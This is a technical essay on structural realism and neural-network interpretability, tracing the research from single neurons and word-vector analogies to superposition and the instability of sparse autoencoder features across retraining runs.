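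This also affects what "nature" can mean in Worrall's position. In physics, it means whatever underlies the equations. Nothing underlies a network's numbers, so the closest equivalent is the correct division of the computation into parts, assuming there is only one. A structural realist about networks claims to know relations without knowing that division.

### Four things that could survive

"Structure" could refer to several things, and they don't all support the same conclusion.

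| What survives | How to check | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Individual units | Match each old unit with the closest new one | Realism about those units |
| The subspace they span | Compare the planes or larger spaces that the two sets fill | Realism about a coarser unit |
| Similarities among them | Compare the two tables of cosines | Structural realism |
| Causal relations | Change or remove units and compare the effects | Structural realism, in a stronger form |

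The subspace that a set of features spans doesn't determine how the features are related. For example, directions at 0, 10 and 20 degrees span the same plane as directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, but the first three nearly coincide, with cosines of 0.98, 0.98 and 0.94, while the other three point well away from each other. If a plane survives while the directions in it change, the natural conclusion is that the plane was the right unit and the directions were too fine a division. That conclusion is still realism about an entity, since it only replaces the directions with a larger unit. Structural realism gets support only if some of the relations survive too, such as the angles between several such planes.

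The survival of a subspace is sometimes uninformative. The activations of the smallest commonly studied GPT-2 model have 768 coordinates, and Gerasimov and colleagues train dictionaries of 16,384 directions on them. A dictionary of that size would normally span the entire space, as would 16,384 random directions.

### Two triangles in a plane

A small example shows how these kinds of retention come apart. Let one method find three features, which are vectors of length 1 in a plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Let another method find three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both sets fill the plane. Within each set, any two vectors are 120 degrees apart, so every pairwise cosine is −0.5 and the two tables of similarities are identical. The cosines between the sets are:

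| | 60° | 180° | 300° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 120° | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 240° | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best match for any feature has a cosine of 0.5. Gerasimov and colleagues, following earlier work, count two features as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7, or an angle of at most about 46 degrees. By that standard none of the three features survived, although the plane and all the similarities did.

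The result depends heavily on the matching rule. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the same threshold of 0.7 but ignores the sign of the cosine. Under that rule, 0 and 180 degrees match perfectly, as do 120 and 300, and 240 and 60, so retention goes from none of the features to all of them. In this example the sign should count, because the amount of each feature in an SAE is never negative, so a feature at 0 degrees can't replace one at 180. Chance matches are also much more common in a plane than in a space with many dimensions. Even with the sign counted, turning the second triangle by a random angle would leave it unmatched only about a quarter of the time. In a space of several hundred dimensions, two unrelated directions are usually almost at right angles, so a cosine of 0.7 is unlikely to occur by chance.

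Now suppose that the next layer depends only on the first coordinate. Adding one unit of each feature in turn changes that coordinate by 1, −0.5 and −0.5 for the first set, and by 0.5, −1 and 0.5 for the second. No pairing of the features makes these lists match. So two methods can produce features with the same similarities to one another but different effects on the next layer.

The triangle a method finds depends on the data. The first set rebuilds the activation (1, 0) with one feature, while the second requires one unit each of the features at 60 and 300 degrees. A method designed to use few features will find the first set if most activations lie along its three directions. If the activations are spread evenly around the plane, neither set is better, and the result depends on the random start. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial case of this kind, with 20 planted directions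 in a plane inside a 32-dimensional space, and found that features from that plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time.

The agreement between the two tables is also less impressive than it looks, because any three evenly spaced directions in a plane give the same table. Every off-diagonal entry is −0.5, so we can't tell from the table which new feature replaced which old one.

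### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general version of this worry against Bertrand Russell's claim that we can know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. According to *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928), two systems have the same structure if we can pair their members so that two members of one system are related exactly when their partners in the other are. For example, suppose we draw a dot for each person in a group and join two dots whenever those people know each other. The dots and lines have the same structure as the people and their acquaintance, even though dots and people are different kinds of things.

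Newman then points out that any collection of things can have any structure, provided there are the right number of things. We can pair the things with the members of the structure in any way, and call two things "related" whenever their partners are. So if all we know is that some relation gives the world a certain structure, we know only how many things there are.

The same goes for dictionaries. Suppose an old dictionary has four features, and each is often active together with two of the others, so that the four form a ring. We can number any four features from a new dictionary 1 to 4 and call two of them "linked" if their numbers are adjacent, counting 4 as next to 1. The linked features also form a ring, as would four random directions numbered the same way. So the claim that *some* relation among the new features has the old structure is true of every large enough dictionary, whatever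 the network.

Newman anticipated the reply that "linked" is an artificial relation and that only real ones should count. Once things have names, it is easy to find relations that are real but trivial, such as having names from different alphabets. For features, the equivalent might be having neighbouring numbers in a catalogue. The reply then has to be that only important relations count, but Russell couldn't say which those were, because on his view we know nothing about a relation except which things it holds between.

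Newman's remedy was to specify the relation. Saying that a specified relation has a certain structure is informative, because it can be false. Newman suggested a relation like causal proximity, which we would have to know directly. But then we would know something besides structure, and Russell's claim that we know only structure would be wrong. Russell conceded the point in a letter.

Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, defends structural realism against the charge of triviality. Someone who counts two piles of 133 and 123 objects and gets 256 has learned something about the piles, even though arithmetic alone gives the same sum. Votsis argues that a structure scientists find by observation is likewise informative, even if set theory guarantees that the collection of objects could have it. This seems right, but the count is informative only because "how many objects are there?"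 was a definite question before anyone started counting, and a structural claim needs a definite relation for the same reason.

Researchers who study networks can easily follow Newman's remedy by measuring the same relation between two features in the old dictionary and the new one, such as their cosine, how often both are active, or how much one changes when the other is removed. In *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*, Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023) compare language models with brain scans of people taking in the same words, and they raise Newman's objection against their own work. They answer that they compare one specific relation on both sides, namely which words are nearest neighbours. The right word was among a model's ten closest candidates up to about 25% of the time, compared with less than 1% by chance.

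Choosing a relation is not quite enough, because a researcher may still be free to choose the pairing. Ten features can be paired with ten others in 3,628,800 ways, and the best of these will make even two random tables look somewhat alike. Li and colleagues largely avoid this problem because the words determine the pairing. When they fit a map from scans to model, they test it on words they left out of the fitting.

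Causal relations are open to a similar objection. To test whether a network carries out some algorithm, researchers choose a map from its activations to the algorithm's variables. They then replace part of an activation with its value from another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. They also got perfect scores on this test from language models with random weights, using the task of working out who received something in a sentence. Those models can't do the task, so the perfect scores must have come from the map.

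The usual protection is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. Sutter and colleagues point out that this assumes something about how networks store information, and that without the assumption there is no principled way to decide how complex the maps can be. So even a causal claim about structure depends on which maps the researcher allows, and the structure doesn't determine that choice. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) uses Fresnel and Maxwell to argue that truth has more to do with invariance than with probability, and makes the related point that calling something invariant means little without specifying which changes leave it the same. A researcher who says that structure survived should likewise be able to say which relation survived, between which methods, and under what pairing and map.

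### What a telling test would need

A test of whether retained structure supports structural realism should meet four conditions:

1. The method does not guarantee the retention. If an SAE rebuilds activations almost perfectly, the rebuilt activations must have nearly the same table of similarities among inputs as the originals. Finding that this table survived a change of method is like finding that two accurate copies of a photograph look alike. The relation has to be one that could have come out differently, such as which features affect which others.

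2. The researchers state the relation beforehand, along with the pairing and the threshold. Otherwise they face Stanford's complaint that realists identify the true parts of a theory only after seeing what survived. There is also a statistical reason. If someone tries 20 unrelated measures, and each has a 5% chance of showing agreement by luck, at least one will do so 64% of the time.

3. The relation carries the method's success. Fresnel's formulas pass because the predictions about reflected light came straight from them. For a network, one could scramble the relation, leave everything else alone and see whether the method's predictions get worse. Suppose researchers predict the effect of removing a feature from its links to later features. Scrambling the links should then ruin the prediction. If scrambling them makes no difference, their survival doesn't explain why the method worked.

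4. The relation is absent in an untrained network with the same design and random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any relation that survives there must come from the data, the design or the method. This is a real possibility, because even random weights tend to keep similar inputs similar. The perfect scores that Sutter and colleagues got from untrained language models are a clear case of a match that fails this condition.

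## From neurons to directions, 2013 to 2022

The first researchers to look for meaningful parts inside large networks mostly studied single neurons. They could read a neuron's activation directly, and neuroscientists had already reported brain cells that respond to faces or even to particular people. By 2022 many researchers had switched to studying directions in activation space and treated the neuron as a special case.

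### Neurons that match a concept

An early success was a neuron that detects faces. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion connections on unlabeled frames from 10 million YouTube videos. They then tested each neuron on 37,000 images, 13,026 of which were faces, using the best of 20 cut-off values for each. The top neuron classified 81.7% of the images correctly, compared with 64.8% for answering "no face" every time.

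Picking the best of many neurons inflates the measured accuracy, so the controls matter more than the score. The best neuron in the same network with random weights reached only 67.0%. When Le and colleagues removed the frames with faces from the training data, the best neuron reached 72.5%, about as good as a simple linear filter. The original neuron's ability therefore depended on training with faces, although it still misclassified nearly one image in five.

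*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) used crowd workers to interpret units, which are neurons that the network applies at every position in an image. The workers looked at the parts of images that activated a unit most and named what they had in common. Based on their answers, about 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. Units in early layers tended to respond to colours and simple elements, and units in later layers to objects and scenes.

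*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) describes a text-processing network with 4,096 units, one of which tracks whether a review is positive or negative. Applying a single cut-off to that unit's value classified 92.30% of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all the units. The one unit is therefore nearly sufficient for this task, though the other 4,095 may also carry information about sentiment.

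### The comparison with random directions

These results don't show whether neurons are more meaningful than other directions. Christian Szegedy and colleagues tested this in 2013. They collected the images with the highest activations along random directions in a layer, and found that these images made as much sense together as the images that most activated a single neuron. If they are right, a researcher who finds a meaningful neuron has picked one of very many meaningful directions.

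In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted the units that detected particular concepts, instead of relying on impressions. They used images in which people had marked where each of 1,197 concepts appeared. For each unit, they highlighted the places where its activation was in its top 0.5%, then divided the overlap between the highlighted area and a concept by the total area the two covered. They counted the unit as a detector if the result was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since a highlighted area and a concept that each cover 100 pixels need to share only 8 of them (8/192 is about 0.042). But Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

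They then applied a random rotation to a layer of 256 units in AlexNet, an image network they had trained to recognise scenes. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. The network performed no worse, because the next layer can undo the rotation before using the activations. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the method, reports a significant drop in both networks tested.

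So neurons in these networks match concepts more often than random directions do. But a fifth of the concepts still had a detector after a complete rotation, so random directions sometimes match a concept too. That may be why random directions looked about as good as neurons when people judged them by eye.

### Neurons with several meanings

Some neurons don't match a single concept. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes adjusting an image until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible, to find out what the neuron responds to. For some neurons in the later layers, this often produced the same hybrid, such as a yellow dog combined with a bathtub, whatever the starting image.

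In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave a clearer example from InceptionV1, another image network, where one neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether cats and cars share some subtle property, but found no sign of one in the images that activate the neuron most, which contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic. Such neurons make a computation much harder to follow, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections.

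The same essay contains some of the best evidence for single neurons. InceptionV1 has a family of neurons that detect curves, each at a different angle. As an image that activates one of them rotates, that neuron's activation fades and the neuron for the next angle activates instead. Olah and colleagues also found a method for detecting curves in the weights, and when they set weights by hand to implement it, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

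Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads this information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The researchers suggested that this saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. They called this superposition, and defined features as directions, with neurons as one kind of direction.

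But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores only two features, one along (0.6, 0.8) and the other along (−0.8, 0.6). Both neurons respond to both features, yet the two directions are orthogonal, so a rotation could align each feature with a single neuron. Superposition is the stronger claim that a layer has more features than dimensions, which means no rotation can give every feature its own axis.

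### Differences between word vectors

Meanwhile, language researchers had found evidence that didn't depend on neurons. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, studied a network trained to predict the next word in 320 million words of broadcast news. The network learned a vector for each word. They found that the difference between the vectors for "apple" and "apples" was about the same as the difference between those for "car" and "cars", and that the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was very close to the one for "queen".

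They tested this on 8,000 grammar questions such as "see is to saw as return is to what?". The method computes saw − see + return and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. It got 39.6% right, whereas guessing gets a small fraction of a percent. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) used a simpler network on a new set of 19,544 questions. The network answered 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar correctly.

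The claim is that two differences between vectors are nearly equal, so it is about relations between vectors and doesn't require anyone to interpret a coordinate. For a structural realist, this is much more promising than the claim that a neuron detects faces.

But the analogies are weaker evidence than the famous example suggests. The usual method excludes the words in the question from the possible answers. When Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed this restriction, the nearest word was the starting word, such as "king", in 93% of cases. With the restriction, the method scored about 60%, but choosing the nearest neighbour of the starting word scored about 24%, and 70% for plurals. Reversing the questions should make no difference if the offsets are consistent, but accuracy on American cities and their states fell from 69% to 17%. Linzen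 attributes this to several cities sharing a state, so their offsets can't all be the same.

The shortcut doesn't explain the remaining advantage of about 36 percentage points, but that advantage may not come from the network either. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) reports that analogies already appear in the main components of a table of how often words occur together, and that they persist even after every word pair that illustrates the relation is deleted from the text.

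### More features than dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) brought the neuron and word-vector results together. It describes a "linear representation hypothesis" with two parts. The first is that one can break a network's activations down into features that make sense independently. The second is that each feature corresponds to a direction, so an activation is a weighted sum of directions. One reason to expect this is that a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature stored along a direction in a single step, by multiplying and adding.

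To find out whether such a network could store more features than it has dimensions, they trained very small ones on artificial data. Each input x is a list of feature amounts, most of them zero. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector h and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature, and b is an offset. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training penalises the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on more important features.

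Take three equally important features, A, B and C, in two dimensions. According to Elhage and colleagues, the best arrangement when all three are equally sparse is an equilateral triangle, with directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.866), C = (−0.5, −0.866)

The dot product of any two feature directions is −0.5. So if only A is present, with value 1, then h = (1, 0) and the readings for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two false readings are interference. ReLU sets them to zero because they are negative, so the network recovers the input perfectly. When two features are present, interference makes the recovered values inaccurate.

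| Features present | Readings for A, B, C | After ReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

The alternative is to give A and B an axis each and ignore C, which produces an error of 1 whenever C is present. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. The average error is then p for this arrangement and 1.5p² + 1.5p³ for the triangle. If features are present 5% of the time, the triangle's error is 0.004, compared with 0.05 for ignoring C. If they are present half the time, the triangle is worse, at 0.56 compared with 0.5. Superposition therefore reduces the average error only when features are sparse. It also needs the nonlinear ReLU step, without which the interference would remain even when only A was present.

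The trained networks behaved accordingly. When a network had two dimensions for five features of varying importance, and the features were usually present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. The number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger networks have room for many more features.

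Elhage and colleagues built the features into their data, so they knew which ones the network should contain. Nobody has a list of the features a language model should contain, and Elhage and colleagues write that it is very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks. The argument that real networks use superposition rests mostly on polysemantic neurons, and in 2026 some researchers said the field had misread that evidence.

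The idea that features are directions also had critics. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that scaling all of a layer's activations up or down can switch neurons in later layers on or off. This changes the computation without changing the direction, so direction alone can't fully explain what the network computes.

### What survives a rotation

Rotating the axes shows which of these findings are about units and which are about relations. For example, suppose four made-up word vectors have a first coordinate that stands for royalty and a second that stands for gender. Replacing (x, y) with (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y) rotates them.

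| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| man | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 1.4) |
| woman | (1, 3) | (−1.8, 2.6) |
| king | (3, 1) | (1.0, 3.0) |
| queen | (3, 3) | (−0.6, 4.2) |

The analogy still works, because king − man + woman is (3, 3) before the rotation and (−0.6, 4.2) after it. The rotation also preserves all distances and angles. But the first coordinate no longer stands for royalty. Someone who looked at it alone would think "queen" was most like "man".

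The toy model has the same property. Its output depends on W only through WᵀW, the Gram matrix of the feature directions, so rotating the whole triangle doesn't change what the network recovers. Training determines the 120-degree angles but not which way the triangle points.

| Finding | After a rotation |
|---|---|
| A neuron detects faces | Lost, although some direction still does |
| A unit tracks the sentiment of reviews | Lost, although some direction still does |
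| A neuron responds to both cats and cars | Lost, although some direction still does |
| 256 units match a certain number of concepts | About 80% lost |
| King − man + woman is close to queen | Kept |
| Three features are 120 degrees apart | Kept |
| The network classifies images with a certain accuracy | Kept, if the next layer undoes the rotation |

The relations in the table survive because rotations preserve distances and angles by definition. They could not have failed this test, so passing it is no evidence that they describe the network correctly. The table also understates how much survived from the neuron period. Researchers who adopted directions kept the curve detectors, which also count as directions, and gave up the general claim that each neuron stands for one thing. They did not rotate anything. The best-supported old units therefore survived this change of unit along with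 the relations, as a selective realist would expect.

Rotating the sums before ReLU also changes what the network computes. Suppose the sums going into two neurons are (1, −1). ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If we first rotate the sums with the same formula as before, we get (1.4, 0.2). Both numbers are positive, so ReLU leaves them alone, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The network would now pass on a negative value that it used to remove. Bau and colleagues avoided this problem by rotating the activations after the nonlinear step.

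Elhage and colleagues call a set of axes like this a privileged basis. When the toy networks had a nonlinear function in the middle layer, many neurons each came to represent a single feature, and more neurons became polysemantic as the features became sparser. In another test, networks with 40 neurons were trained to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs. When the inputs were sparse enough, the networks handled more than 40 of them by using neurons that mixed several inputs. A table of distances between activations doesn't record which axes the nonlinear function acts on, so a structural realist who believes only in those distances misses part of how the network works.

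The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary in theory but not in practice. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training procedure that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. According to the post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, if one rotates the space of a network's weights, trains the network by plain gradient descent and then reverses the rotation, the result is the same as without the rotation, whereas Adam produces a different network. The choice of axes can therefore affect what a network learns even when it doesn't affect how the finished network runs.

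## Sparse autoencoder features, 2023 to 2026

Work on toy networks in 2022 showed that superposition was possible, but the overlapping directions in real language models still had to be found. From 2023 the usual tool for finding them was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a large dictionary of such directions. Researchers could train an SAE twice and check whether it learned the same directions, and often it did not.

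### From activation to features and back

An SAE handles one activation vector at a time. Its encoder computes how much of each feature is present by multiplying the activation's coordinates by that feature's encoder weights, adding the results and an offset, and replacing a negative sum with zero. A sparsity rule keeps most of these amounts at zero. The decoder then multiplies each amount by the feature's direction and adds the results.

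Here is a made-up SAE with three features for a layer with two coordinates. The offsets are zero and the activation is (3, 4).

| Feature | Encoder weights | Sum | Amount | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, −0.75) | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Q | (−1.5, 1) | −0.5 | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| R | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | (3, 4) |

The original sparsity rule, which Bricken and colleagues used in 2023, is a penalty in the training loss:

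loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the amounts)

The second term is an L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight. With λ = 0.1, the loss in the example is 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Three units of P and four of Q would also rebuild (3, 4) exactly, but the loss would be 0.7, so training favours R. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together, on 8 billion activations in this case. It also holds every direction at length 1. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming any sparser, by halving the amounts and doubling the directions' lengths.

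The L1 penalty makes the SAE slightly underestimate the amounts. For example, lowering R's amount from 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.005. Later designs try to avoid this. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest amounts for each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a batch of tokens as a whole, so some tokens can have more than k. JumpReLU sets an amount to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, which training adjusts separately for each feature. The choice of design greatly affects how many features come back when someone trains the SAE again.

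The loss has no term for what a feature means or what later layers do with it, so finding that a feature has a sensible description and a matching effect on the network's output is some evidence about the network.

### What researchers claimed

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. When they replaced the neurons' activations with the output of a 4,096-feature SAE, the network kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP block provides. A run with the largest dictionary kept 94.5%.

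Bricken and colleagues also trained a second transformer from a different random start, and a separate SAE for it. For each feature of the first SAE, they found the feature of the second whose activity on the same text was most similar. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. By this measure, features were a better unit than neurons. They conjectured that there is an idealised set of "true features", which an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would return.

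In 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) identifies two central claims in that work, that SAEs produce interpretable features and that changing the features' values can steer a model. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features. Anthropic's examples included features for the Golden Gate Bridge and for transit infrastructure. When asked for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store, the model normally answered "Walk." With the transit feature set to five times its highest normal value, it answered "Walk across the bridge."

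Ronge and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment on an open model, Llama 3.1. They reproduced basic steering, but the result was sensitive to the layer, the strength of the change and the context. They also had trouble distinguishing features with similar themes.

### Splitting and absorption

The first reason to doubt that features are units came from Bricken and colleagues' own dictionaries, which showed feature splitting, where one feature in a small dictionary corresponds to several in a larger one. With 512 features, one feature responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 there were three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384 there were many more.

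Bricken and colleagues didn't think this was a serious problem. In their view, a small dictionary summarizes the true features and a larger one fills in the detail. But they noticed that features could merge as well as split when the dictionary grew, so the larger dictionary was not simply a finer version of the smaller one.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". The feature's F1 score was 0.81. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a detector's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds.) Yet the feature stayed at zero on the word "short", which the model could spell.

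A separate feature for the word "short" had taken over, which Chanin and colleagues call absorption. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's. But the feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". When they removed that component from the "short" feature's direction, ablating the feature no longer had much effect on the spelling task.

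The sparsity rule explains this absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present in the amount 1. Two separate features incur an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them can rebuild the same vector with an amount of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can use the combined feature whenever "short" appears without making an error. In a test with four planted features, the SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with a more general one, the specific feature absorbed the general one in the same way.

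Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. This counts heavily against the feature as a unit, because the gap at "short" results from the rule the SAE uses to divide up information that the network does have. A structural realist might find some comfort in the fact that the gap appears where one concept implies another. Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers might even use absorption to work out which features imply which.

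### No canonical dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue against the idea of a right dictionary size, which might exist if larger dictionaries only added detail. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into others).

To test completeness, they trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. Adding those 657 features to the smallest SAE reduced its squared error by almost 10%, so it had lacked some information entirely rather than just representing it coarsely.

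The test for atomicity used a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on another SAE's directions instead of a network's activations. Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 directions to rebuild each of a large SAE's 49,152 directions from about four of its own. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts such as scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E.

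A simpler case shows why large dictionaries end up with such combinations. Six features are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, with two active for a blue square. An SAE with room for nine features can have one for each combination of colour and shape, so that only one is active for a blue square. The larger dictionary gives sparser activations, but "blue square" is no more basic than "blue" and "square".

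The evidence against atomicity is weaker than the evidence against completeness. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions it was reconstructing. It also has its own sparsity rule, so its parts may be no more basic than the features it breaks down. But Leask and colleagues could replace the meta-SAE's directions with the nearest ones from an ordinary SAE of similar size and lose little accuracy, so small dictionaries do seem to contain many of the components of large ones. This relation between dictionaries survives a change of size, even though many of the features don't.

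Leask and colleagues also compared SAEs of the same size and found that 94% of the features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.7. At the time, this left open the possibility that each size had its own definite dictionary.

### A different random start

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, removed most of that hope. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initialization. They then paired the features one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the features' directions and once using their encoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

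In a dictionary of about 32,000 features on Pythia 160M, a small open model, 42% of the features were shared, compared with 30% in a dictionary of about 131,000 on Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features had good descriptions, so a researcher who trains a single SAE will miss interpretable features without knowing it.

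The gap between 94% and 30% is partly due to differences between the SAEs. Leask and colleagues used an L1 penalty on GPT-2, and some of their dictionaries were small. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with L1 penalties than with TopK, and less overlap as dictionaries grew. They concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of the features the network truly uses.

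Two SAEs can perform about equally well even when most of their features don't closely match. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on smaller amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations. For Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features closely matched the reference after training on 5 million activations, and 29% did after training on 50 million. But the SAE trained on 5 million activations was only modestly worse than the reference at preserving the network's predictions, and the one trained on 50 million was about as good.

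This directly supports the third step of the pessimistic induction, that a method can succeed without having found the network's parts. If two SAEs both succeed but disagree, and only one dictionary is correct, then at least one of the SAEs must be wrong. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two dictionaries will converge with more data under certain conditions. The most important is that there is a single best dictionary, apart from the order of its entries, and that training finds it. Nobody has shown that real networks meet this condition.

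### Ninety-six dictionaries

Comparing SAEs in pairs can show how many features recur, but not whether some are more likely to recur than others. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same billion activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, in the same order. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token.

For each feature of one SAE, they checked whether each of the other 95 SAEs had a match, meaning a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They call a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs (91 or more) had a match, and unstable if at most 5% (four or fewer) did. Requiring one-to-one pairing gave nearly the same matches.

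By this rule 52.2% of the features were stable and 9.8% were unstable, or about 8,600 and 1,600 features. The other 38% were somewhere in between. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. (The paper also gives 44.7% and 8.0% for the same layer and dictionary size, so the decimals don't mean much.)

As Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of features fell and then levelled off near 8%, while the stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly. The shares also varied widely between networks and layers. At the same dictionary size, 21.9% of features were unstable in layer 4 of GPT-2, 3.1% in layer 10, and 0.5% in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. The highest unstable share was 46.8%, for a dictionary of 65,536 features on Pythia 160M.

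The type of SAE mattered too. The table compares types on layer 7 of GPT-2. Variance explained is the share of the activations' variation that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
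| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity. Among plain TopK SAEs, allowing more active features improved reconstruction but made the features less stable. The share of unstable features was 5.3% with 32 active features and 11.8% with 80.

The small SAE at the start of this section suggests one reason for the difference between L1 and TopK. If TopK keeps the two largest amounts, P and Q rebuild (3, 4) perfectly, and so does any other pair of directions on either side of it, so the loss is the same for all of them. An L1 penalty is lower for some pairs than for others, so the result depends less on the random start.

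But a rule that nearly always gives the same answer may be consistently wrong. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in SAEs with L1 penalties too, so a "starts with S" feature could reappear in every run and fail to activate on "short" each time. Stability under retraining is a minimum requirement for a unit and doesn't show that the unit is correct.

### Which features do the work

Gerasimov and colleagues next asked how much stable and unstable features contribute. They removed N stable features from the SAE's output and, in a separate test, 4N unstable ones. The larger number compensates for unstable features being active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. By these averages, it overcompensates, since 4 × 0.18% is 0.72%.

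Removing the unstable features hardly changed the variance explained, while removing far fewer stable ones reduced it substantially. The researchers found the same pattern when they put the damaged reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next token.

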